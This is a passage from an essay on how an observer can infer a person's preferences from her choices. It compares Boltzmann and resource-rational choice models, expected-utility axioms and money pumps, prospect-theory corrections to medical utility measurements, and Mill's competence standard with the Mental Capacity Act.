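The model fails when errors all point the same way. Imagine an employee who chooses between two pension funds, A and B, on a form that arrives with one box already ticked. She keeps the ticked fund nine times in ten, whichever fund it is. An observer who sees only her choices, and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1, reaches these conclusions:

| Forms she receives | How often she picks A | Inferred advantage of A |
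|---|---|---|
| A always ticked | 90% | ln 9 ≈ 2.2 |
| B always ticked | 10% | −2.2 |
| Each ticked half the time | 50% | 0 |
| A ticked three times in four | 70% | 0.8 |

Whoever prints the forms determines which preference the observer infers. Changing β rescales the numbers but never makes the first two rows agree. Collecting more forms only makes the observer more confident in whichever answer the mix of forms produces.

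The even mix gives the right answer if she has no preference between the funds. But an observer who relied on it would think she chooses at random, when anyone who controls the form can largely decide what she picks.

An observer could keep the model by redescribing the options, so that "fund A, already ticked" and "fund A, not ticked" become different outcomes. The model would then assign the chooser a utility of 2.2 for leaving a box alone. This fits her choices perfectly, much as "the last apple" explained the polite dinner guest's choice. It also implies that a system could serve her by ticking boxes in advance, whatever the boxes were for.

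### Choosing as well as limits allow

The refined version of the view explains her behaviour better. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon argued that people "satisfice": they settle for something good enough instead of finding the best option. Bounded rationality is the broad term for decision-making with limited resources such as time and memory. Computational rationality and resource rationality both name the more specific claim that people make the best use of these resources. In Ortega and Braun's example, an antelope that tried to compare every escape route from a predator would probably die before it finished.

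Ortega and Braun put this into mathematics by charging for thought. A person starts with a habit p₀, the probabilities with which she would choose each option if she did not think at all. Thinking moves her to new probabilities p, and it costs more the further she moves. She chooses p to maximise

$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The first sum is her expected utility. The second is zero if she sticks to her habit and grows as she departs from it, and 1/β is the penalty for each unit of departure. The logarithm comes from two main requirements. The penalty must be larger for making a less probable event happen, and it must be the same whether a question is settled in one step or two.

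At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one option to another must gain her nothing. The derivative with respect to p(x) therefore has the same value μ for every option:

$$U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} + 1\right) = \mu$$

Solving for p(x), and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}}$$

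The probability that she chooses an option is proportional to p₀, her habitual probability of choosing it, times exp(β × utility). When thinking takes a lot of effort, β is close to 0 and she follows her habit. When thinking takes no effort, she picks the best option. If her habit favours no option, p₀ cancels out, which leaves the Boltzmann formula.

The employee's habit is 0.9 for whichever fund is already ticked on the form. If the two funds are worth the same to her, the exponential terms cancel and she keeps the ticked fund 90% of the time. The formula explains this without assuming that she prefers either fund or likes ticked boxes.

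An observer can also use the formula to uncover a preference when she has one. Suppose fund B is worth 1 more to her than fund A, and β is 1. She then keeps B 96% of the time when the form ticks B, and keeps A 77% of the time when it ticks A. The log odds of keeping the ticked fund are 3.2 and 1.2. Half the difference between them is 1, her preference for B, and their average is 2.2, the strength of her habit. The observer must see both kinds of form and assume that her habit is equally strong for either fund.

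She could choose this way without calculating any of this. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure in which options come to mind at random, the likelier ones sooner, and the person takes the first that passes a test of being good enough. Better options pass more often. The effort depends on how demanding the test is and how common good options are, so she need not inspect every option, even if there are a million. In the paper's simulation, a more demanding test led to better choices, but each increase in effort improved them less than the last.

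Matějka and McKay derive the same formula for someone who does not know what the options are worth and has to make an effort to find out. The effort is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would expect to ask. The habit term in their version is the probability, before she looks into the options, that she will pick each one, and it depends on what she already believes. An employee who thinks her employer has already ticked the sensible fund has good reason to leave the box alone rather than spend her evening comparing funds. This version also avoids Debreu's objection, because a commuter who knows in advance that the two buses are equally good ignores one of them.

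Experiments support the habit term as a description of behaviour. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) had 200 people online learn which of three keys earned a reward for each image. The formula predicts that errors will favour keys the person often presses for other images, whereas the plain Boltzmann model spreads errors evenly over equally bad keys. Participants' choices favoured the frequent keys, and did so more under time pressure. Models without a penalty for complex behaviour could not reproduce the results. The experimenters could identify errors because they had decided which keys earned rewards, but someone watching the employee does not know which choices are correct.

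### Estimating a bad memory

A limited memory can also give a person false beliefs. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, mention someone who looks for a lost phone in places that seem irrelevant to an onlooker. Her search makes sense given what she wrongly remembers. Zhu and colleagues built a model of such a person and a method for estimating how bad her memory is from her actions.

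Their simulated agent moves through a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent earns a reward only if it reaches the arm with the matching object. The reward is larger the sooner it arrives. At every step, the agent forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. It uses its remaining memories to work out which arm is likely to be right, then chooses its next move by the Boltzmann formula, where the utility of a move is its long-run value to an agent with that memory.

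With a perfect memory (θ = 0), the agent looks into the room once and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, it makes extra observations before it leaves. At θ = 0.7, it forgets the object on the way and goes back to check. With no memory (θ = 1), it never looks and turns at random. An observer who assumed a good memory would mistake the second trip for dithering, but it is a sensible way for this agent to earn the reward.

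The observer sees the agent's surroundings and moves but not its memories. The estimation method, a nested particle filter, keeps many guesses about θ and, for each one, many guesses about what the agent currently remembers. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. After 100 steps, the average error in θ was about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error had already fallen by 90% by step 45. But different memories can lead to similar moves. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the estimate hovered between 0.4 and 0.6 before it settled.

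Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that used these estimates. It mostly did not intervene when agents had good memories. It gave forgetful agents reminders and some directions, and relied more on directions for agents with almost no memory.

All the agents were simulated, and they followed the same model of memory that the observer used. The observer also knew the layout of the maze and what the agent wanted. It therefore inferred a memory limit with the reward already known, whereas preference inference has to find the reward. An agent with no memory skips the room and turns at random, but so would an agent with a perfect memory that only wanted to reach either arm quickly. An observer that knew neither the agent's memory nor its reward could not tell these two apart, though only the first needs directions.

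### Which limits to remove

The employee's choices are ambiguous in the same way. Matějka and McKay show that an observer can rewrite the habit term as a bonus added to an option's payoff. If λ is the effort each unit of information takes, the bonus is λ ln p₀, and the formula turns back into the ordinary Boltzmann model. For the employee, the ticked box has a bonus λ ln 9 larger than the unticked one, or 2.2 when λ is 1. This equals the fondness for ticked boxes that the ordinary model needed to fit her choices. Her choices are therefore consistent with treating the bonus as either a limit on her attention or a taste.

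The overlap extends beyond this formula to all additive random utility models, in which people add a random term to each option's utility and pick the option with the highest total. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that limited attention can produce the same choice probabilities as any such model, for a given set of prior beliefs and a suitable cost of information.

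Changing her situation can sometimes distinguish the two explanations. If she could learn about both funds without spending any time or effort, a bonus that came from inattention should disappear, while a real liking for leaving things alone should remain. But if she understands both funds, slightly prefers the other one, and still keeps the ticked one, the observer could either conclude that she likes defaults or look for another limit, such as a fear of regretting the switch, though that fear might instead reflect something she values.

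An observer with enough freedom to choose a person's limits could make any behaviour look like the best that person can do, just as a suitable reward function made the donut eater perfectly rational. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may avoid the impossibility result, because it restricts how people can plausibly go wrong and gives researchers hypotheses to test. For example, people may overestimate the chance of extreme events because they judge from a few remembered cases, and they may fall back on habit because planning takes time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also call resource rationality a "forgiving" standard, since it allows for mistakes and gives more weight to choices that people made after longer thought.

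This is a good reply, because psychologists can measure memory and reaction times without first knowing what a person wants from her pension, so the observer can't invent whatever limits suit the data. Resource rationality also excludes the anti-rational donut eater, since she would be using her powers of thought to get what she doesn't want. But it does so by assuming that people use thought to get what they want, which is again a normative assumption. Measuring someone's limits also doesn't settle which of them the observer should remove when asking what she prefers.

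The donut eater could resist the shop window with enough effort, but she does as well as she can on either of two accounts of why she gives in. On the first, the effort of resisting is an obstacle, like the effort of reading a pension brochure, and she prefers salad. On the second, the pull she feels is how much she wants a donut when she sees one, so it is part of her values, and she prefers donuts on the evenings when she passes the shop.

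According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, resource rationality ties a person's preferences to how she would act if she were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. That seems right for a forgetful person looking for her phone, but not for a woman who loves detective novels. With unlimited reasoning ability, she would work out who the murderer is in the second chapter and find the rest dull. An observer who treated her slow reasoning as an obstacle to her real preferences would conclude that she does not want detective novels.

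The employee's reluctance to study the two funds may combine both kinds of limit. She may be reluctant partly because she reads financial documents slowly and partly because she would rather spend the evening with her children. In the formula, 1/β combines the two, so the observer has to decide which part to remove before asking what she would choose without it.

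## The view that expected utility is the benchmark and biases should be subtracted

Many economists hold that a rational employee would compare the two pension funds by what each is likely to be worth to her, regardless of which box was already ticked. An observer who knows how much the ticked box biases her choice can subtract that effect and treat what remains as her preference. This method measures her against expected utility, which is a demanding standard.

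### What the standard requires

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, states the core of the standard in terms of prospects, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A lottery ticket is a prospect, and so is a pension fund. A person meets the standard if there is some utility function u such that she likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y exactly when

$$\sum_o u(o)\,p_X(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o u(o)\,p_Y(o)$$

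where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under X.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this formula in the 1940s from four axioms about preferences. Completeness means that, given any two prospects, she prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, since the chance of getting C is the same either way. Many people violate this axiom in a pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais. Continuity means that if she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good to her as B.

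Economists who use the standard to identify mistakes usually add three more requirements. The first is that a person's probabilities must obey the rules of probability theory. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. She would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

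Her preferences must also stay consistent over time. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. If she divides each amount by one plus the delay in days, 100 dollars now is worth 100 to her and 110 tomorrow is worth 55, but 100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and 110 in 31 days about 3.4. On the thirtieth day she will change her mind and take the 100 dollars. Someone who discounted by the same percentage every day would not change her mind, because the extra day's wait would always reduce the value of the larger amount, relative to the smaller, by that same percentage.

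The last requirement is that wording makes no difference to her choice. If she accepts an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it, she should also accept it when told that 10% die.

### From four axioms to one scale

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy the four axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. The proof also shows how to measure her utilities. Suppose the donut eater likes salad best, a donut second and no dinner least. We can set the utility of salad at 1 and of no dinner at 0, then ask her what chance of salad, with no dinner otherwise, would be exactly as good as a donut for sure. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a chance exists. If she says 60%, the utility of a donut is 0.6.

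By independence, the observer can replace the donut, wherever it appears in a gamble, with a 60% chance of salad. A coin flip between a donut and a salad then becomes an 80% chance of salad (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1). She should therefore prefer the coin flip to a 75% chance of salad with nothing otherwise, even if nobody has ever offered her either.

This is a strong practical argument for the standard if a system has to act for her in new situations. If her preferences ran in a circle, no single utility function would represent them, and the system could justify almost any choice by citing one of her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that AI alignment researchers have traditionally gone further and assumed that any sufficiently advanced system will act as an expected utility maximiser. To act on human values, such a system would first have to turn them into a utility function, whether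 or not they came in that form.

The theorem shows what follows if someone satisfies the axioms, not that she should satisfy them. The money pump is the best-known argument that she should.

### The dean and the three contracts

Gustafsson gives an example set in 1955. A university has offered you a full professorship at 5,000 dollars (contract A). The dean also has an associate professorship at 5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at 6,000 (C). You prefer A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank is worth the slightly lower salary. But you prefer C to A, because 1,000 dollars is a lot of money. The dean lets you swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and you pay him a 20-dollar bribe for each swap. You now hold the contract you started with and have lost 60 dollars, and the dean can offer you the same swaps again.

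You could escape if you knew what the dean was planning. You would foresee that once you held B, you would pay to get back to A, so swapping C for B would mean ending up with A and less money. You prefer C to that, so you would stop after the first swap. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version of the pump and offers another.

In the new version, the dean announces three offers in advance, and the meeting ends as soon as you accept one. The first is to pay 20 dollars and keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. If you turn down all three, you keep A for nothing. You reason backwards from the third offer, where you would take C because you prefer it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and you would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus 20 dollars. If A is worth over 20 dollars more to you than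 B, foresight leads you to pay for something you already had.

This argument relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability: what it is rational to do at any point depends only on the options still open, not on those already passed up. A person who could make a plan and stick to it would turn down all three offers and keep A. Gustafsson argues that this way of avoiding the loss has its own problems when spelled out in detail. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, is more skeptical of the pump, noting that people can avoid exploitation without fixing whatever is irrational about their preferences. Levy argues that the same problem affects a newer version that doesn't spread the trades over time. If so, the loss of money is at best a symptom, and we still need an explanation of what is wrong with the cycle itself.

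Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally define what it means to be safe from money pumps. They show that behaviour can meet this definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), Sugden also gives an economic reply, modelling an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers with incoherent preferences. He finds that the overall effects of the money pumps are benign. If one dean charges 20 dollars a swap, another will offer the same swap for 19, and the price falls until little profit is left.

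Sugden's reply weakens the claim that cyclic preferences are expensive, but it doesn't show that they are rational. It also depends on competition, and there would be none if only one dean offered contracts. Still, if an observer calls your preferences a mistake because they harm you, the harm has to be real, and in many markets it may be small.

### Must she be able to compare everything?

The case for completeness is weaker than the case against cycles. Suppose a woman has no preference between a job as a teacher and a job as a nurse. She isn't indifferent between them, because she would still have no preference if the teaching job paid 500 dollars more. If she holds the teaching job with the extra 500 dollars, she may swap it for the nursing job, and then swap that for the teaching job without the 500 dollars, which leaves her with the job she started with and 500 dollars less.

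According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Elliott Thornley answers that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an offer she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the better-paid teaching job, she refuses the worse-paid one. This rule makes her choice depend on her past, so it conflicts with decision-tree separability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the conflict as a reason to doubt separability, whereas Gustafsson would take it as a reason to doubt the rule. I find the rule hard to fault, since she only has to remember what she gave up in order to follow it.

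Defenders of completeness point out that it need only cover the options in the decision at hand, not every imaginable pair of outcomes. That helps when someone is choosing from a dinner menu, but the woman with two job offers has no ranking of the options she is deciding between. A system that gave her one anyway would steer her towards a career before she had formed a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that many systems could do without a complete ranking, because people use them for bounded tasks. A program that books her flights has to rank flights, but not careers. They also cite a result that, for a large class of utility functions, nobody could compute perfectly consistent choices in a reasonable time.

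### True preferences

The axioms constrain only how a person's preferences relate to one another, so a woman could satisfy all of them while turning down salad because she wrongly believes it contains nuts. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi therefore defined a person's "true preferences" as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Her actual choices may differ from these because of false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotions. His later definition required only that she have all the relevant information and make full use of it.

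Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argued for steering people towards better choices without taking any options away, use a similar test. They hold that people choose badly by their own standards when they would decide differently with "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of self-control". In one of their examples, cafeteria customers take more of whatever food they meet first, at eye level. The perfectly rational agents of economics textbooks, whom Thaler and Sunstein call Econs (everyone else is a Human), would choose the same lunch however the food was arranged.

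Neither test includes transitivity or independence, so getting from either test to expected utility requires assuming that a calm, careful and fully informed person would satisfy its axioms. Thaler and Sunstein support their case with a chess novice who loses to an expert because of inferior choices. But both players want to win, so they share a standard for judging moves. Lunch has no such agreed aim, so an adviser must know how much the donut eater cares about taste and how much about health before telling her that she has chosen badly.

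Harsanyi's condition about emotion has a similar gap. He excludes strong emotions that hinder rational decisions but allows those that help. An observer who says that her craving for the donut hinders her must already think that she would decide better without it.

### Subtracting a bias from a refused bet

Suppose a woman refuses a coin flip that would win her $150 or lose her $100. Ordinary caution about money hardly explains this. A common assumption is that utility is the logarithm of wealth, so each extra dollar matters less the more she has. Under that assumption, she would refuse only if she owned less than $300 in total.

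Prospect theory, the leading descriptive account of choice under risk, explains the refusal by loss aversion. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and give losses extra weight. Its inventors, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, later estimated the median weight at 2.25. If we ignore any curvature in her utility and any distortion of the probabilities, the bet is worth

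$$0.5 \times 150 \;-\; 2.25 \times 0.5 \times 100 \;=\; 75 - 112.5 \;=\; -37.5$$

and she refuses. An observer who treats the extra weight as a bias sets it back to 1. The bet is then worth 75 − 50 = +25, so her "corrected" preference is to accept.

The weight of 2.25 made no difference to that conclusion. She would refuse the bet with any weight above 1.5, and its corrected value is always +25. The correction implies that everyone who faces this bet wants to take it, whatever they chose. This result comes entirely from assuming that an extra unit of money is worth the same to her however much she has, and that losses ought to count the same as gains.

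Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a stable trait. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, describe several papers claiming that it depends on context and disappears when the stakes are small. They respond that those papers may define loss aversion in a way that mixes it up with other effects, such as the weighting of probabilities. But even large and stable loss aversion would not by itself be a mistake. Someone who has thought calmly about a bet and still dreads losing 100 dollars more than she would enjoy winning 150 may refuse it and still pass Harsanyi's test.

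### Correcting what patients say

In medicine, the same subtraction can determine which treatment a patient receives. Analysts measure how bad an illness is with the method that gave the donut a utility of 0.6. They ask people what chance of full health, with death otherwise, would be as good as living with the illness for certain. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) observed that this method and a second one, in which people give a length of life instead of a probability, produce systematically different utilities for the same illness, although under expected utility they should agree. They propose assuming that people answer as prospect theory describes, inferring the utilities behind the answers, and using those to calculate the best treatment by ordinary expected utility.

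The correction runs as follows. Let full health have utility 1, death 0, and the illness h. A patient who takes the illness as her reference point sees full health as a gain of 1 − h and death as a loss of h. If she is indifferent at probability p, and λ is the weight she puts on losses, then

$$p\,(1-h) = \lambda\,(1-p)\,h \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{p}{p + \lambda(1-p)}$$

With λ = 1 this gives h = p, the usual estimate. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, asked economics students in Murcia such questions. For 24 years with some trouble walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety, the median answer was p = 0.68. With λ = 2.25, h falls to 0.49. If the analyst also corrects for how people distort probabilities, using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, h falls to about 0.40.

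Suppose an operation would restore the patient to full health 60% of the time and otherwise kill her. A doctor using the uncorrected figure of 0.68 would not operate, but one using the corrected figure of 0.40 would. Yet the patient said she would want at least a 68% chance before taking such a gamble, so the analyst has used her answer to recommend one that it rules out. The 2001 paper proposes the corrected figures only when the analyst cannot go through the answers with the person and resolve the biases together.

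The correction has better support here than it does for the coin flip. People seem to take whatever stays fixed in a question as their reference point, so what counts as a loss depends on how the analyst asks it. It is hard to regard an effect that depends on the form of the question as part of how much the patient minds being ill. In one earlier experiment, the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the method used to measure it. If a correction brings the results of different methods closer together, that is some evidence that it has removed an effect of the methods.

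It is less clear how far the correction brings the methods into agreement. In the 2001 experiment it eliminated the discrepancy between the two methods. The 2007 study tried five methods on two health states and three lengths of life, which gives 60 comparisons between pairs of methods. Under expected utility, with each year of life counting equally, 44 comparisons showed a significant difference. Correcting with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters reduced this to 33, and parameters fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to 15, though a theory with more adjustable parameters will always fit better. The students also differed widely. For a patient who gives losses no extra weight, the original figure of 0.68 was already right, and a correction based on the median would lead to an operation she has good reason to refuse.

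### Working out the bias and the preference together

Tversky and Kahneman's numbers came from other people's choices, but Evans and colleagues showed in 2015 how an observer could estimate a person's biases, beliefs and preferences together from her own behaviour. They used the map with the cafe and the donut stores, which also has a noodle shop.

Two of the simulated agents have the same tastes and the same hyperbolic discounting, but only one correctly predicts her own future choices. Alice is naive, meaning she expects her future self to weigh things as she does now. She sets out for the cafe by the shortest route, but it passes a donut store and she goes into the store. Beth is sophisticated, meaning she predicts that she would go in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

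If Alice discounts distant rewards, her route can show that she values the cafe more than the donuts, even though an observer who saw only where she ended up would rank donuts first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donuts are worth 10 to her, that she starts three steps from the donut store and five from the cafe, and that she divides every reward by one plus the number of steps to it. At the start, the donuts are worth 10/4 = 2.5. She sets out for the cafe only if a sixth of its value is more than 2.5, so the cafe must be worth more than 15. One step from the donut store, the donuts are worth 10/2 = 5 and the cafe is three steps away. She gives in to the donuts only if a quarter of the cafe's value is less than 5, so the cafe must be worth less than 20.

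The observer doesn't know in advance that Beth is naive, or how steeply she discounts. The model therefore weights every combination of tastes, beliefs, type of agent, discount rate and random error by how probable it makes the observed route. Several explanations usually remain plausible. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth's detour might show that she is avoiding donuts, or that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

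Besides the experiment described earlier, two others asked people to explain the routes. In one, 120 people saw the agent go to the cafe twice, then rated four explanations for a new route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the other, 31 people saw Alice's route and 40 saw Beth's, with no earlier episodes, and wrote their own explanations. Most of these matched something in the model, and the three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for people and the model. But false beliefs and plain preferences now ranked above temptation for both. Some people supposed that Alice hadn't known there was a closer donut store, or that she liked the other one better.

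So people were most likely to see temptation when they already had evidence of what the agent wanted. The experiments also measure agreement with human judges, who may share the model's errors, and the paper calls for better ways to test such algorithms. Hyperbolic discounting counts as a bias because the model defines the agent's preferences as her utilities before discounting, not because the experiments showed it to be one. Alice's wish for a donut when she is standing next to one is therefore a distortion from the start.

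### Were the axioms meant for this?

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object to the whole procedure. They argue that economists adopted the axioms because they made formal models tractable, not because anyone had shown that people live better by following them. Behavioural economists then found that people don't follow the axioms, but kept them as the measure of welfare. Rizzo and Whitman compare the axioms to the rules of chess, which define the game, and contrast them with the rules of safe driving, which define how to drive well. A person who breaks the axioms is not "rational" in the economist's sense, but it takes a separate argument to show that she is choosing badly. She might be discovering what she likes as she chooses, or have better things to do than make all her preferences consistent.

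The history alone doesn't settle much, because people can adopt a rule for convenience and later find good reasons for it, which Gustafsson's money pumps are meant to provide. Defenders add that violations become less common among experienced people and among those with time and incentives to learn, as one would expect if the violations were errors. They also think the standard is more flexible than it looks. If the employee takes the ticked box as advice from an employer she trusts, "the recommended fund" is a different option from "the other fund", and keeping it breaks no axiom.

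Rizzo and Whitman answer that if an economist may redescribe the options after every violation, the axioms rule nothing out. In reply, the defenders allow a redescription only where the new detail could plausibly matter to the person. This is reasonable, but what counts as a mistake then depends on a judgement about what people can sensibly care about rather than on the axioms, as with the polite guest and the last apple.

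Rizzo and Whitman propose a broader idea of rationality that allows preferences to be incomplete, changeable and inconsistent. Defenders of expected utility can fairly reply that the two haven't said clearly which patterns of choice it would rule out. An observer who used it could come close to concluding that the donut eater wants whatever she eats.

Another objection from Rizzo and Whitman seems to me the most damaging, because it would stand even if every violation were a mistake. The axioms can show that preferences conflict, but not which to give up. You could break the cycle in the dean's office by reversing any one of your three preferences, and depending on which, your favourite contract would be A, B or C. Alice could become consistent by walking past the donuts, or by admitting at the start that she was going to eat them and heading for the nearer store. Rizzo and Whitman point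 out that one could as easily treat the short-sighted preference as correct and adjust the long-range plan to match.

The usual response is to go back to Harsanyi and ask which preference Alice would keep if she were calm and well informed. That is a better guide than the axioms, but it assumes that the question has one answer. Sugden argues in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that the "inner rational agent" who would give that answer has no basis in psychology.

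## Mill's view that a competent person's choice stands

Under a standard drawn from John Stuart Mill, Alice's decision stands if she has working faculties, knows the relevant facts and is deciding something that concerns only herself, whether or not it fits her other decisions. An observer doesn't have to guess which preference she would keep if she were calm and well informed. Mill set out the standard in *On Liberty* (1859) as a limit on what governments and neighbours may force people to do. He wasn't trying to infer anyone's preferences, so an observer who uses his standard for that purpose has to add further steps.

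### The man on the unsafe bridge

Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back. Mill doesn't count this as a real infringement of liberty, because he takes liberty to mean doing what one wants, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". The man wants to reach the other side and wrongly believes the bridge will take him there.

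Mill then supposes that an accident is possible but not certain. He argues that only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk, so the official should warn him and let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

Most of Mill's standard comes from these cases. The person must be an adult, her faculties must be working at the time, and she must know the facts that bear on the choice. Mill requires only modest ability. He thinks anyone with "any tolerable amount of common sense and experience" should arrange her life in her own way, which is best because it is her own, not because it is best in itself.

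The choice must also concern only herself, or other people who consent freely and without being deceived. Mill knew that almost anything a person does can affect others indirectly, so he limited this condition to direct effects. Whether an act meets the condition can depend on the circumstances. Ordinary drunkenness is a person's own affair, but Mill would let the law penalise a man for getting drunk if a court had already convicted him of a violent act committed while drunk. Idleness is also a man's own affair unless it stops him from supporting his children.

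### What other people may do

Mill thinks other people may advise, instruct and persuade a competent adult, as long as they don't force her. They may press their advice on her when she hasn't asked for it, and may avoid her company if they dislike how she lives. In his view, the law may also require a chemist to label a poison, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what it is. But he objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because this would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible to get, for people with a legitimate use for it.

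He also objects to milder forms of pressure. He argues that taxing alcohol only to make it harder to get differs from banning it "only in degree", because the tax is a ban for anyone who can't afford the higher price and a fine for everyone else. He thinks limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation treats working people as children. He accepts that a government that needs revenue may tax alcohol, since it has to tax something.

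Mill makes an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. He would not enforce the contract, even if the man understood it and signed it freely. He begins his explanation with the claim that a voluntary choice is evidence that what someone chooses is "desirable, or at the least endurable, to him". A man who stays in a hard job gives new evidence of this every day, because he could leave. A slave can't leave, so his staying is no evidence that he finds his position tolerable.

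The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes this as a principled exception, because the value of making one's own choices also counts against a choice to give up all later ones. Mill thought his reasons applied far beyond slavery, but he didn't say exactly how far. He suggested that, apart from contracts about money, perhaps no agreement should leave a person with no freedom to back out. So a woman who signed a promise in January never to eat another donut could presumably change her mind in June.

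### A threshold for the person

To apply the competence standard, we look at the condition a person was in when she made each choice, rather than comparing her choices with one another as the expected utility standard requires. In the dean's office, you preferred contract A to B, B to C and C to A. Expected utility implies that at least one of these preferences is a mistake. Under the competence standard, all three stand if you understood the ranks and salaries and were thinking clearly. The refusal to risk $100 for an even chance of winning $150 also stands if it was made competently.

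In this sense Mill's standard is weaker, since it requires less of an informed adult. But a person can meet either standard without meeting the other. A delirious patient's preferences could satisfy every axiom, for example, and Mill would still let other people intervene.

The standard also differs from Mill's similarly named test of "competent judges" in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argues that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Competent judges are people who have experienced both of the pleasures being compared. If they would not give up one for any amount of the other, Mill considers the first to be of higher quality.

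These judges need experience of both pleasures, and their preferences are supposed to show which is more valuable. Competence in *On Liberty* requires no such experience, and a competent person can still choose wrongly. A woman who has never tasted salad can't judge whether salad or donuts give the better pleasure, but her choice of a donut for dinner still stands. Even if everyone who had tried both preferred salad, they could tell her so but couldn't stop her from eating the donut.

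### A legal threshold

Anyone who applies the standard needs to know how much ability is enough. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, offers a working test. It presumes that a person can make her own decisions until someone shows otherwise. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of the following:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
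- retain that information long enough to decide
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision
- communicate the decision by some means

The test applies to one decision at one time, so a person may have the capacity to choose her dinner but not to sell her house. She may also lose capacity during a fever and regain it a week later.

The Act adds that nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. Mill would have welcomed this rule. He complained in a footnote that juries treated any unusual detail of a person's daily life as evidence of insanity, and that courts could then set aside the person's will.

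The Act and Mill's standard differ in some respects. The Act's test is whether a person can understand the facts, while the bridge case depends on whether the man knows them. A healthy man might also be too lost in thought to notice a danger without having a disturbance of the mind in the Act's sense.

The ability to use or weigh information is the hardest of the four to assess. Suppose a woman refuses an operation because she dreads the scar. An assessor may think she has given the scar too much weight and conclude that she can't weigh the information. Under the rule on unwise decisions, the assessor must not draw that conclusion from her refusal alone. But the rule doesn't define weighing, so the assessor still needs some view of how a person who can weigh information would do it.

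### Should the threshold rise with the risk?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock have defended a sliding scale of competence, on which a person needs more ability to make a decision when it could lead to greater harm. A patient could accept a safe and effective antibiotic with only a rough idea of what it does, but she would need to understand much more to refuse it when the infection might kill her.

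This means a patient could be competent to say yes but incompetent to say no to the same question. The philosopher Mark Wicclair has objected to this asymmetry. Defenders of the scale accept it because the two answers carry different risks. But it gives doctors a way to respect a patient's decision only when she agrees with them, which is close to what the rule on unwise decisions forbids.

An alternative is to keep the required ability fixed and demand more evidence of it when the stakes are higher. Let q be the probability that the patient has the required ability. Let A be the loss from overriding her if she has it, and H the loss from letting her decide if she doesn't. Overriding her has an expected loss of qA, and leaving her alone has an expected loss of (1 − q)H. Overriding does less harm on average when

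$$q \;<\; \frac{H}{A+H}$$

If the two losses are equal, doctors should override her only when she is more likely than not to lack the ability. If H is nine times A, they should override her unless they are at least 90% sure that she has it. The ability is the same in both cases. This account is easier to defend than the sliding scale, because it explains why doctors take more care over a dangerous refusal without adding a new kind of incompetence.

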